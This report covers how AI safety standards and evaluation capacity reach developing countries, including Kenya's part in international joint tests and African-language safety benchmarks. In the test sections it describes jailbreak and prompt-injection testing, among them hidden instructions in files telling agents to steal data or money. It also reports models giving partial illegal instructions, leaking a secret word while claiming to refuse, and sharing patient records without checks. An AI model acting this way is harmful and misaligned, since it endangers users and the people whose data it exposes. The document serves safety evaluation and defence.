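# How AI safety standards and evaluation capacity are transferred to developing countries

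## What is transferred, by which routes, and why states adopt it

AI evaluation is the empirical testing of an AI model or system for capabilities, failures and risks. A tester may score a chatbot's answers to several thousand fixed questions (benchmarking) or try to trick the system into harmful behaviour (red teaming). AI assurance is the wider practice of assessing whether an AI system deserves trust and communicating the result, by evaluation, audit or certification. Institutions in rich countries have done most of this work, mostly in English, but AI users are far more widely spread. India and Brazil send ChatGPT more visitors than any country except the United States, according to Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

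Tests written for one society can miss what goes wrong in another. The English-language benchmark BBQ measures social bias based on race, religion, gender, disability and several other traits, but not caste. A model could therefore do well on it and still discriminate by caste in India. Such gaps are one reason governments, UN agencies, standards bodies, charities and companies now try to pass testing methods and rules on to developing countries, and to adapt them in the process. The supplier in such a transfer is the state, body or company that offers standards, training, money or technology, and the recipient is the developing state that takes them up.

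### Norms, capacity and practices

Written norms are the most visible thing suppliers pass on. They include binding laws such as the European Union's AI Act, non-binding principles and national strategies, and standards. A standard is a published specification or agreed practice that is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

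Evaluation capacity is the staff, computing power, model access, test data, money and mandate that a body needs to run evaluations and repeat them. Governing practices are the routines by which a state acts on what it knows about AI. For example, a ministry's purchasing office might demand test results before it signs a contract, or a hospital might report an AI tool's misdiagnosis to a regulator, which then warns other hospitals. These routines need little computing power but require officials who know what to ask for and have the authority to refuse a purchase.

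Cai and Guan (2026) write in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that it is easy to get developing countries onto a list of signatories. They argue that real inclusion means those countries can evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets and obtain computing power.

Legal text is easier to transfer than testing capacity because it takes far less work to reuse. A drafter in any capital can download the AI Act and reuse its definitions without repeating the years of negotiation behind them. A testing team can't be copied this way. Dias describes the work of making a version of BBQ for India. Local evaluators went through the question templates by hand, removing some, changing others and adding new ones, and human annotators checked the templates for relevance. The evaluators then machine-translated them into seven Indian languages, had translators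 verify the output, and developed new metrics before they could run an experiment.

Hardware is a further cost. AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Dias puts the minimum for testing a medium-sized or large model at four to eight of them, each with 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory. Renting GPUs from Google's cloud costs from about $500 a month for the weakest to $64,000 for the strongest. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI. Testers of commercial models also pay the developer for each query. An evaluation describes only one version of one model, so a country has to pay again to test the next version, whereas a law stays in force until someone repeals it.

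Part of evaluation capacity can be copied as easily as a law. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a software framework for running tests, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation gives away a tool called Project Moonshot. This saves testing teams the long time it would take to write such software themselves. But a team still needs the right to query a model and people who know the language well enough to, for example, tell a threat from a joke in Hindi.

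Development scholars make a similar distinction for public policy more generally. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) accept that some problems have a single technical solution, such as a cheap vaccine, that every country should adopt unchanged. But they argue that schools, courts and regulators depend on officials making many discretionary decisions face to face, so each country has to work out much of how to run them for itself. By that reasoning, test software is more like a vaccine, while deciding which harms matter in Nairobi and how a regulator should respond to a failed test is more like the work of a court.

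### The gap at the start

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI reviewed seven prominent AI governance efforts outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. It found that seven countries were party to all seven efforts, while 118, most of them developing, were party to none. The count is two years old, and governments have held further summits since, including one in India in February 2026. It also measures only participation in written norms and the talks that produce them, so a country could leave the group of 118 by signing an agreement without becoming better able to test a model.

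Funding and computing infrastructure give a better idea of capacity. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in Africa and 4,438 in the United States. Dias compiles the sums that governments have set aside for AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop ways of testing them) or similar work. The table compares each sum with the $38,001 that, according to Dias, Stanford University's HELM project paid in fees to query commercial models for one large benchmark run.

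| Government | Allocation, US dollars | Share that HELM's model fees would take |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 82 million | 0.05% |
| United Kingdom | 65 million | 0.06% |
| European Union | 51 million | 0.07% |
| Canada | 36.5 million | 0.1% |
| Brazil | 7 million | 0.5% |
| India | 2 million | 1.9% |

Britain's allocation is more than thirty times India's, but the comparison is rough because the Indian and Brazilian figures are initial allocations for trust and safety work, while the others are institute budgets for 2025. Most of the figures come originally from an October 2024 paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the American figure is based partly on a budget submission to Congress. They show how unequal governments' funding was at the start, but are a poor guide to spending in late 2026.

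HELM is also now a historical example. It tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task, with more than 17 million queries. On top of the fees, the open models, which anyone can download and run, took about 19,500 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would add $39,000 and bring the cost of the whole run to nearly 4 percent of the Indian allocation, excluding salaries. Newer runs can cost much less. *MedHELM* (2025), a suite of 35 medical benchmarks, estimates that one round of testing for nine models costs at most $11,739 at May 2025 prices.

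Fees of this size would stop a university department or a small charity, but not a national institute, even one with $2 million. If such an institute tests little, it probably can't match salaries abroad, lacks test data in the country's own languages, or doesn't have enough money to repeat the work the next year. A benchmark's price doesn't include these costs. Dias's interviewees name several of these problems, and one adds that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the staff to take on AI at all.

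### Seven routes

Suppliers use at least seven routes, and a single project often combines two or three.

- Aid grants: a donor government or foundation pays for a project, as Germany's development agency GIZ did for a method of AI risk assessment that its partners piloted in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region.
- Training: experts teach officials, as when the organisation AI Safety Asia held a two-day course for Indonesian directorate-level officials and a four-day course for the managers who carry out AI policy.
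- Joint testing: institutes from several countries divide one evaluation among themselves and publish the results together.
- Standards bodies: delegations agree on a specification in an organisation such as ISO, and any country may then adopt it.
- Copied laws: a legislature takes a foreign statute as its model.
- Infrastructure finance: a foreign state, company or development bank pays for data centres and networks, or lends the money for them.
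- Corporate credits: an AI developer or cloud company gives researchers a limited amount of free use of its models or chips.

Each route transfers some things better than others. Copying a law transfers only text, and a loan for a data centre pays for machines that a government may never use for testing. Training can leave behind people who know how to question a vendor, provided they stay in their jobs. Joint testing comes closest to teaching evaluation through practice, though how much a participant learns depends on its share of the work.

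### Why governments adopt

Political scientists and sociologists studied how policies spread between countries long before AI came up, mostly in connection with privatisation, free trade and democracy. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) reviews that research and groups the explanations into theories of coercion, competition, learning and social construction. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), an earlier article on the spread of liberal policies, calls the last of these emulation.

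Coercion means that a powerful state or an international lender threatens sanctions or promises aid to get the policy it wants. In AI, the clearest example so far is pressure against adopting standards. Dias reports that foreign governments responded to the EU's AI Act by threatening tariffs and other trade measures, because the act applies to companies based overseas. A developing country that imposed similar requirements could expect similar threats, and few could ignore them, least of all those that depend on foreign aid.

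Competition theorists argue that governments adjust their rules to attract investment and sell exports. In AI, this pressure works both against regulation and for it. Many policymakers in developing countries hold back from regulating AI because they see regulation as an obstacle to innovation. But one of Dias's interviewees said that the companies in developing countries that carry out AI assurance are mainly those with international clients, and that they do so because of legal requirements such as the AI Act. A government with many such exporters has a reason to align its own law with Europe's. This evidence comes from one interview, so the size of the effect is unknown.

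In this literature, a government learns when its own experience or another country's changes its view of what works. In 2025, eight governments and the EU jointly tested AI models in ten languages. They concluded that safeguards were weaker outside English and that machine translation of the data was not good enough. It would be an example of learning if one of them responded by paying native speakers to write its test questions.

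Under emulation, a government adopts a policy because experts and international organisations see it as the mark of a well-run state, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. Emulation may have partly shaped the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024. Okolo and Raji (2026) note in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the strategy shares some of its language with the EU's AI Act and accepts the need to meet international best practice. But this shared wording is weak evidence of blind copying, because the African Union did not copy Europe's risk levels. Its own categories include environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' water use, and risks to African values.

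The four mechanisms are hard to tell apart in practice because each can produce the same document. Brazil's proposed AI law resembles the AI Act in requiring risk and impact assessments for different categories of system. Its sponsors may have studied the European law and liked it, wanted easier access to the European market, or thought that a modern state ought to have such a law. The text alone doesn't show which. In the conclusion to a later book on the spread of economic and political liberalism, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons find strong support for competition and emulation. They doubt that governments learn in the rational way economics textbooks describe, because that takes more information and better inference than governments can manage. Governments had decades of results to study for those policies but have almost none for AI rules, so learning probably matters even less here, except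 on narrow technical matters like translation.

Donors also have their own motives for providing aid. *Who gives foreign aid to whom and why?* (Alesina and Dollar, 2000) found that political and strategic considerations shaped which countries received aid from which donors as much as the recipients' economic needs and policies did. A shared colonial past and political alliances were major determinants, though countries that became more democratic did receive more aid, other things being equal. The study predates AI aid by two decades, but there is no obvious reason why a donor's AI aid should be less self-interested than the rest of its aid. Self-interested aid can still be useful, and the finding bears more on who receives help than on whether the help works. A country of little strategic value to any donor may wait a long time for testing equipment, however badly it needs it.

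Recipient governments also have some choice, despite outside pressures. Cai and Guan describe governments choosing among American, European and Chinese models, though constrained by a shortage of capital and dependence on foreign technology. Some gain more freedom to choose by bargaining through regional bodies, others by rewriting global principles to suit local institutions.

### Adoption on paper

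A government that adopts a policy for the sake of appearances, or to please a donor, may adopt it only on paper, taking over the form of a rule or institution without the means or powers that make it work. Pritchett and colleagues call this isomorphic mimicry and give a literal example from the Solomon Islands. After the violence of the early 2000s, an international assistance mission set out to restore justice there, and its showcase projects were a modern courthouse and a jail that each cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year. The jail held a handful of inmates, magistrates visited infrequently, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

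Their explanation is based on how an organisation earns legitimacy. It can do so through results, such as clearing cases, or by showing that it has copied a model that experts abroad have declared best practice. Results are slow and uncertain, while a building or a statute is quick to produce and easy for a donor to count. When donors reward the form whether or not it works, copying it is sensible, and an official who tries something unfamiliar takes a risk for no gain. *Looking like a state*, a book chapter by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock on the same idea, describes this as "looks like" substituting for "does".

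Pritchett and colleagues add a second trap, premature load bearing, in which outsiders give a new organisation tasks that are too complex too soon, and the strain undermines whatever ability it was building. A data protection office with a few lawyers would be in this position if a new law told it to certify medical AI. The underlying problem is that capability takes a long time to build. At their pace since independence, the 15 states that scored lowest for capability in 2008 would need an average of 672 years to reach Singapore's level. This figure is a linear extrapolation from subjective ratings, not a forecast, but it suggests that three years is a short time for a project to build capability.

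AI clearly carries this risk, since a strategy is the easiest of these things to copy. By Okolo and Raji's count, about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025, but that count does not measure how many governments have carried out what they adopted. It would also be unfair to assume that every unfunded institute exists only for show. A body that opened last year with four staff looks the same from outside whether its government plans to expand it or leave it as it is. Its later conduct is better evidence, such as whether it has run a test, published a result that embarrassed someone, or stopped a purchase.

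### Who designs a test and who runs it

Even a recipient that takes part in real tests may have little control over them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide which harms are tested and which tasks, measures and scoring are used. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that an evaluation needs.

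A 2025 joint test of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, shows the split. Kenya's institute, the only one from a developing country in the international network of such institutes, wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Another institute, which co-led the exercise, ran the tasks and scored the results with its own instruments. Kenya thus held part of the design authority, which Adan and colleagues call content authority, because it supplied tasks within a framework that others had set. It held no documented infrastructure authority.

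Adan and colleagues name four arrangements, according to who holds which kind of authority.

| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls the infrastructure, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Others control the design | Extractive collaboration: the participant supplies data, labour or some tasks | Execution without design: the participant runs tests that others wrote |
| The evaluator controls the design | Dependent innovation: the evaluator writes the test but cannot run or sustain it without outside resources | Constrained independence: the evaluator writes and runs the test, within a tight budget |

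What counts as control over infrastructure is debatable. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will, but they treat credits from an AI or cloud company as giving partial control at best. Grants also end, however, and all twelve African evaluation projects in their study ran on time-limited resources. None of the projects that had authority over design but not infrastructure achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

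The split is still useful because the two shortages call for different help. More free computing time could help Kenya repeat the test when the next model comes out, but it would not give Kenya a say in how a joint test scores fraud.

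## Kenya in the joint tests of the AI safety institutes

Kenya took part in that test as a member of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose other members are the EU and eight rich countries. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy were also possible members at the launch but did not join. Kenya is still the only African member, although Rwanda has offered to host a regional testing centre.

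Philip Thigo, Kenya's Special Envoy for Technology, represented the country at the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. He had been a member of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI since October 2023. According to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, he argued that the network would help countries share knowledge and avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation.

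A separate body, which the test reports call Kenya AISI, does the technical work. The reports credit the same four Kenyans in both exercises it worked on. Adan and colleagues write that Kenya AISI has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power.

### What the network does now

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes run joint tests, compare methods and write guidance. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus on measurement to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

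In February 2026 the UK's AISI published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points on which the network's members agree. One is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently depending on where people use a system. By then the network had evidence for this from two joint tests, some of it from Kenya.

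The network's first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), followed in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. It is a manual for third-party evaluators, such as firms that assess models for businesses and governments, and covers choosing a benchmark, writing the code, running the test and keeping logs. It advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions, typically 70 to 80 percent of the total, and to report results only from a separate set that they have not looked at. Where an AI model does the scoring, it recommends that people check a representative sample of the scores.

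A new testing team in a developing country could use much of this, but the manual covers only automated tests, mostly of model capabilities, and assumes that the evaluator uses existing tests. It leaves out safeguard testing, tests of agents and building new evaluations, which are the kinds of work Kenya has done in the network. It also gives no guidance on what an evaluator with little money should do first. France's institute suggests an answer in a post summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): evaluators should work out which decision the test will inform, then run a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, that post belongs to a series by the Canadian, French, Singaporean and EU institutes. Kenya's institute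 is not listed as a contributor.

### The multilingual exercise

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot in November 2024 that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one of the benchmarks in 14 languages and found that the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. No African institute has a documented role in that analysis.

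Kenya first took part in the second exercise, in February 2025, which tested whether safeguards hold outside English and whether an AI model can judge the results. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps.

1. The institutes assembled 699 English prompts from three datasets. The benchmark group MLCommons had written 400 of them, Meta 251 and a Japanese research institute 48. They covered five kinds of harm: privacy violations, infringement of intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards or instructions.
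2. Institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They combined human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages received only part of the set.
3. Singapore put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on its Moonshot platform. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing setup changed the results.
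4. A third AI model, the judge, labelled each response as acceptable or not, and as a refusal or not.
5. Human annotators labelled the responses as well, following a guide that Singapore had written. Kenya's institute did this for Kiswahili. Where people and the judge disagreed, the human label counted.
6. Singapore analysed the results as a whole, and the institutes wrote up the languages they had annotated.

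The safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. For both models, the share of acceptable responses in every language was within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English result. The share averaged 85.1 percent for one model and 73.7 percent for the other. Results in Mandarin and Japanese were also worse than in English, so the problem was not confined to low-resource languages, those with little digital text or speech for training and testing. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

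Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models gave acceptable responses only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a harm category.

Kenya's annotators described these failures. In one case, a model gave part of the instructions for something illegal before stating that it was illegal. In another, it revealed a secret word while saying that it would not. Some responses mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the prompt word for word or answered a different question. The English versions of the same prompts sometimes produced a plain refusal.

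The judge disagreed with people on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. The rate for Kiswahili was 5 percent or less, but this is weak evidence that the judge understood the language. Kenya's team found a reply that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), which the judge had not counted as a refusal.

The results come from a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators. The prompts also didn't suit some of the places where people speak these languages. Some referred to Japanese media figures. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's work no longer tested anything in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. It urged the network to consider regional context next time. Canada, a rich country, had much the same difficulty as a poorer participant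 might, because both were working with questions that others had chosen.

### The agentic exercise

The third exercise, in July 2025, let participants add more material. It had two strands. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the second, on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the first strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

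In each task, an AI agent received an instruction and simulated tools for actions such as reading a file or sending a message. Some instructions were plainly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent had to avoid following the hidden instruction without refusing the original task. A third group of instructions was risky because they were vague. For instance, if two contacts had the same name, the agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant before sending private information.

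Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks. Kenya's institute supplied ten new fraud tasks and the tools they needed. These ten tasks made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks and were the only dataset that an institute had written specially for the exercise.

Singapore ran all the tasks, including Kenya's, on Moonshot. It tested two agents, one based on a larger closed model and one on a smaller open model, and used two other models as judges. Kenya translated the material into Kiswahili, annotated the results and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. France and South Korea also ran their own variations. France tried a different model and a different prompt for the judge, and South Korea varied the size of the model and the randomness of its output. In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the models, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the records.

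The agents passed far fewer tasks than the chatbots in the earlier exercise, though the tasks and models differed too much for a direct comparison. Across languages, the larger model passed 46 percent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models. In Kiswahili, the larger model passed 51 percent and the smaller one 20 percent.

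According to Kenya's analysis, the smaller model often switched to English partway through a task. It was also more likely than the larger one to carry out malicious instructions, especially for phishing and impersonation. But the larger model compiled and shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them. Kenya's institute did not report results for its own ten tasks separately, so readers cannot tell from its analysis whether the agents handled them worse than the fraud tasks from foreign benchmarks. That comparison would have been one of the most useful findings.

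The automated judges were much less reliable than before. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. In most categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's figures for Kiswahili, about 38 and 42 percent, are slightly above those ranges. The judges usually erred by being too lenient. Automated scoring makes large tests cheap, so a country whose language the judges handle badly has to pay more people to read the results, or accept scores that make the models look safer than they are.

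### Does Kenya's role show dependence?

Adan and colleagues coded whether each institute led, designed something new or worked only on language and analysis in each exercise, and whether it ran any models. This gave them 29 records, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third, in which the US did not take part.

| Recorded role | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agentic exercise, July 2025 |
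|---|---|---|---|
| Led and ran models | Singapore, UK, US | Japan, Singapore, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Designed new parts and ran models | None | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea |
| Ran models but designed nothing new | None | None | EU |
| Designed new parts, with no recorded model run | None | France | Kenya |
| Language work or analysis only | None | Canada, EU, Kenya, South Korea, US | Canada, Japan |
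| No role on record | The other seven members | None | None |

In Adan and colleagues' coding, every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Japan may be an exception, because *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists it among the leaders of the third exercise, in which no Japanese run is on record. Kenya moved from annotating responses in the second exercise to designing tasks in the third, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in either.

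Poverty may not be why Kenya depends on others. Canada is rich and has a well-funded institute, but its institute has no recorded model runs either, and no recorded design work. Adan and colleagues conclude that the divide reflects how the network shares out the work, not national income. They add that the reports may describe the leads' work more fully than the participants', so some runs may have gone unrecorded. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may also have agreed to specialise in language work.

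Even so, the two countries are probably not in the same position. An institute with Canada's budget could run such tests itself, whereas there is no public evidence that Kenya's could. Four institutes helped design the agentic exercise without leading it, and Kenya's is the only one of them with no recorded runs.

The best evidence that the joint tests transferred evaluation capacity to Kenya would be a test that Kenya ran alone. Repeating the multilingual exercise in Kiswahili should not be very hard. Singapore put the prompts in a public repository, Moonshot is free, anyone can download the two models, and Kenya's staff have already done the annotation once. Running 699 prompts would only require renting a few GPUs for a short time. Yet when Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects up to December 2025, the twelve they selected included none by Kenya's institute outside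 the joint tests. If Kenya has not run a test alone, the price of computing is unlikely to be the whole reason. A shortage of staff or the lack of a Kenyan agency asking for the results seems at least as plausible. The agentic exercise would be harder to repeat, since one of the agents used a closed model that only its developer can provide.

### What Kenya and the lead institutes gain

Kenya's clearest gain from the joint tests is practice. In the second exercise, its Kiswahili analysis gave examples and general observations but no figures. In the third, Kenya broke the results down by model, type of risk and kind of user, and compared the two judges. Singapore supplied annotation guides and automated calculators both times, so the improvement probably came partly from experience. Kenya's team doesn't seem to have grown, though. Adan and colleagues estimate from the author lists that Kenya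 had four contributors in each exercise, while Australia's team grew from seven to 14 and the UK's from four to 11.

Membership also fits into a wider diplomatic effort. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reports that Kenya is working on a declaration on AI safety with countries including Australia and the UK, both members of the network. In September 2026 Kenya also signed a declaration with the American AI developer Anthropic. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation on responsible AI and research. KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration* lists safety and evaluation among the declaration's subjects, but gives no budget, amount of computing power or timetable. Such an agreement might eventually give Kenya's institute better access to closed models, but the institute would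 then have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that provided it.

The findings are less useful in Kenya than they could be. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the multilingual exercise but do not say which one produced which results. A Kenyan hospital choosing between them would learn that one was up to 31 points worse in Kiswahili, but not which one. Seah and colleagues do not name their agents. The government also has no finished AI policy that could guide officials in using test results. The policy, which is separate from the AI Bill 2026, was still in draft in September, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*.

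It is also unclear whether these are the right tests. Liz Orembo, who sits on the technical committee developing that policy, argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that international efforts concentrate on what models can do, while many harms in Africa come from how institutions use them. Examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. A model could pass every joint test and still contribute to such harms, and Kenya's fraud tasks would not reveal them. But Orembo also cites a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested, and a good Kiswahili test could catch that kind of failure.

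The lead institutes gain more concrete benefits, including translated test sets and labels from people who know the languages, which they would have struggled to produce alone. Their software and methods also spread. The network's best practice document gives Moonshot and the British tool Inspect as examples of evaluation software, and it refers readers to Singapore's testing guide and several British posts. New evaluators benefit from the free tools too, but they adopt the leads' ideas about how to test. In return, the leads did most of the organising and presumably paid for most of the model runs.

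### Conditions for future joint tests

As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint test after the agentic exercise. They propose five conditions for future joint tests and apply them to Kenya's role in July 2025.

| Proposed condition | Kenya in the agentic exercise |
|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its measures and scoring. | Partly met: Kenya wrote fraud tasks but did not lead a strand or set the scoring. |
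| Each participant receives model access and computing power directly. | Not met: Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform. |
| The terms of access are in writing, open to all participants and good for several years. | Not shown: the public record gives no duration or right of renewal. |
| Tasks reflect the participants' own risks, and evaluators validate automated judges in each language. | Partly met: the exercise included regional risks, but the judges were among the least reliable in Kiswahili. |
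| Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build. | Partly met: Kenyan staff were co-authors, but no right to rerun or reuse the test is on record. |

The first condition is the most demanding. If every institute scored its own language in its own way, nobody could compare the results, so one institute would have to set the scoring for each category in all the languages. Kenya, for instance, would decide what counts as a failure on phishing in Korean as well as in Kiswahili. That would give it real authority over the design of the tests, but it is a lot to ask of four people. Without more staff, it could become the premature load bearing that Pritchett and colleagues warn about.

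Direct access is easy to arrange for open models. For closed models, the leads would need the developers' consent, both to provide access and to promise it for several years.

The condition on judges would need only a small change to existing practice. The network already tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample, and it could require a separate sample for each language. Kenya's annotators have produced human labels of this kind twice. The leads could then decline to publish automated scores in any language where the judge's scores differed too often from human ones. Based on the 2025 figures, that would probably include Kiswahili.

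The leads could grant a right to reuse the material with little more than a written licence. Singapore has already done most of what is needed for the prompts of the multilingual exercise by publishing them.

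## Safety tests for African languages paid for by aid, grants and company credits

Kenya's institute tested AI through a network of governments. Many others who test AI in African languages work in universities, start-ups and volunteer groups. They rely on foundation grants, foreign aid and free credits from the companies whose models they test, and this support usually ends with the project.

### Why translating an English test is not enough

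In some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave this example at an event described in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A health chatbot that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency. A word-for-word translation of an English test would not reveal the problem, because it would not contain the local phrase.

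Mustafa and Wu (2026) argue in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that a translated test mostly measures how well a model's safety training in English carries over to another language. Of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed, ten tested general ability and 27 tested safety. Low-resource languages were the main focus of nine of the general ability benchmarks but only seven of the safety benchmarks.

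Local subject matter also affects how safely a model responds. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared translated English prompts with versions adapted to African settings. Across English and seven African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2.6 percent of the translated prompts and 10.9 percent of the adapted ones. The share rose in English too, from 1 to 7 percent, so language was not the only cause. The adapted prompts were also more detailed, which may explain part of the increase.

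Testers can also mistake a model's confusion for safety. Across the models Akinode and colleagues tested, refusals of harmful prompts fell on average from 78.1 percent in English to 62.7 percent in African languages, but harmful answers rose only from 15.8 to 17.2 percent. Replies that missed the point accounted for most of the drop in refusals, rising from 6.1 to 20.1 percent. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a test covering ten African languages, in which models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their replies were garbled. This protection may disappear as models improve. On one set of Amharic prompts, Grok 4.3 missed the point much less often than Grok 3 but gave harmful answers slightly more often.

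Safety filters, which screen users' questions and models' replies, have a similar problem. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) reports filter scores of up to 98.6 out of 100 in English, but finds that English scores overstate how well the filters work in African languages.

### From 42,329 attempts to 4,216 tests

GSMA, which represents the world's mobile operators, and Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, built a local test by holding a contest. In March and April 2026, they invited people to find prompts in African languages that made AI models misbehave. Each entry had to include the original prompt, an English version, the model's reply, and labels for the type of risk and attack, according to Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026).

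More than 1,200 people signed up and 320 submitted entries. Anyone in the world could enter, and the organisers did not publish how many entrants were African or spoke the language they wrote in. Zindi offered five cash prizes totalling $5,000, so most contributors earned nothing.

Zindi received 42,329 attempts. *Final Scores Are Live* (2026), a post by the Zindi organiser meganomaly, describes how it narrowed them down. Zindi first rejected entries with missing information or an unsupported language or model. Software that compares meaning across languages then removed thousands of copies and near-copies. Two AI models, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, scored the rest on a 20-point scale that covered whether the reply showed a real failure and whether the attack reflected local culture. Claude Sonnet settled disagreements. Zindi then ran the prompts again and kept only those that reliably produced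 the harmful behaviour. For the ranking, it counted only the strongest submission from each person or team. The published benchmark has 4,216 tests, about a tenth of the original attempts, from 307 contributors.

Running the prompts again was important because one entrant reported, in the discussion under meganomaly's *Scoring Update* (2026), that a made-up model reply had passed the automatic scoring. A second run on the real model should expose such a fake.

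Judging the replies is still a problem, though. GSMA and Zindi mention no check by native speakers, and AI judges are often unreliable in these languages. Akinode and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's labels matched the majority view of three native speakers on about 80 percent of replies in Swahili but only 57 percent in Amharic. Zindi used different judges, which may have been more or less accurate.

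tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* understates the benchmark's coverage. The tests cover 18 African languages, but eight of them account for 95 percent of the total, according to the figures in GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. Swahili alone makes up a third and Hausa more than a fifth. The other ten languages, which include Somali and Wolof, have at most about 210 tests between them. That is too few to show much about a model's safety in any one of them.

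Harmful instructions were the largest risk category, at 14.5 percent of the tests, followed by illegal activity at 13 percent. Misinformation and cybersecurity each made up 9.3 percent, and unsafe medical advice 7.7 percent. These shares depend on what entrants chose to test, so they don't show how often models fail or which harms are most common in Africa.

For the contest, Zindi chose openly available models for African languages, such as InkubaLM from the South African company Lelapa AI, rather than the big commercial chatbots. It listed one model, N-ATLaS, for Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, which together make up 45 percent of the tests. The developers of these models could use the results most directly, by trying to fix the failures that entrants found.

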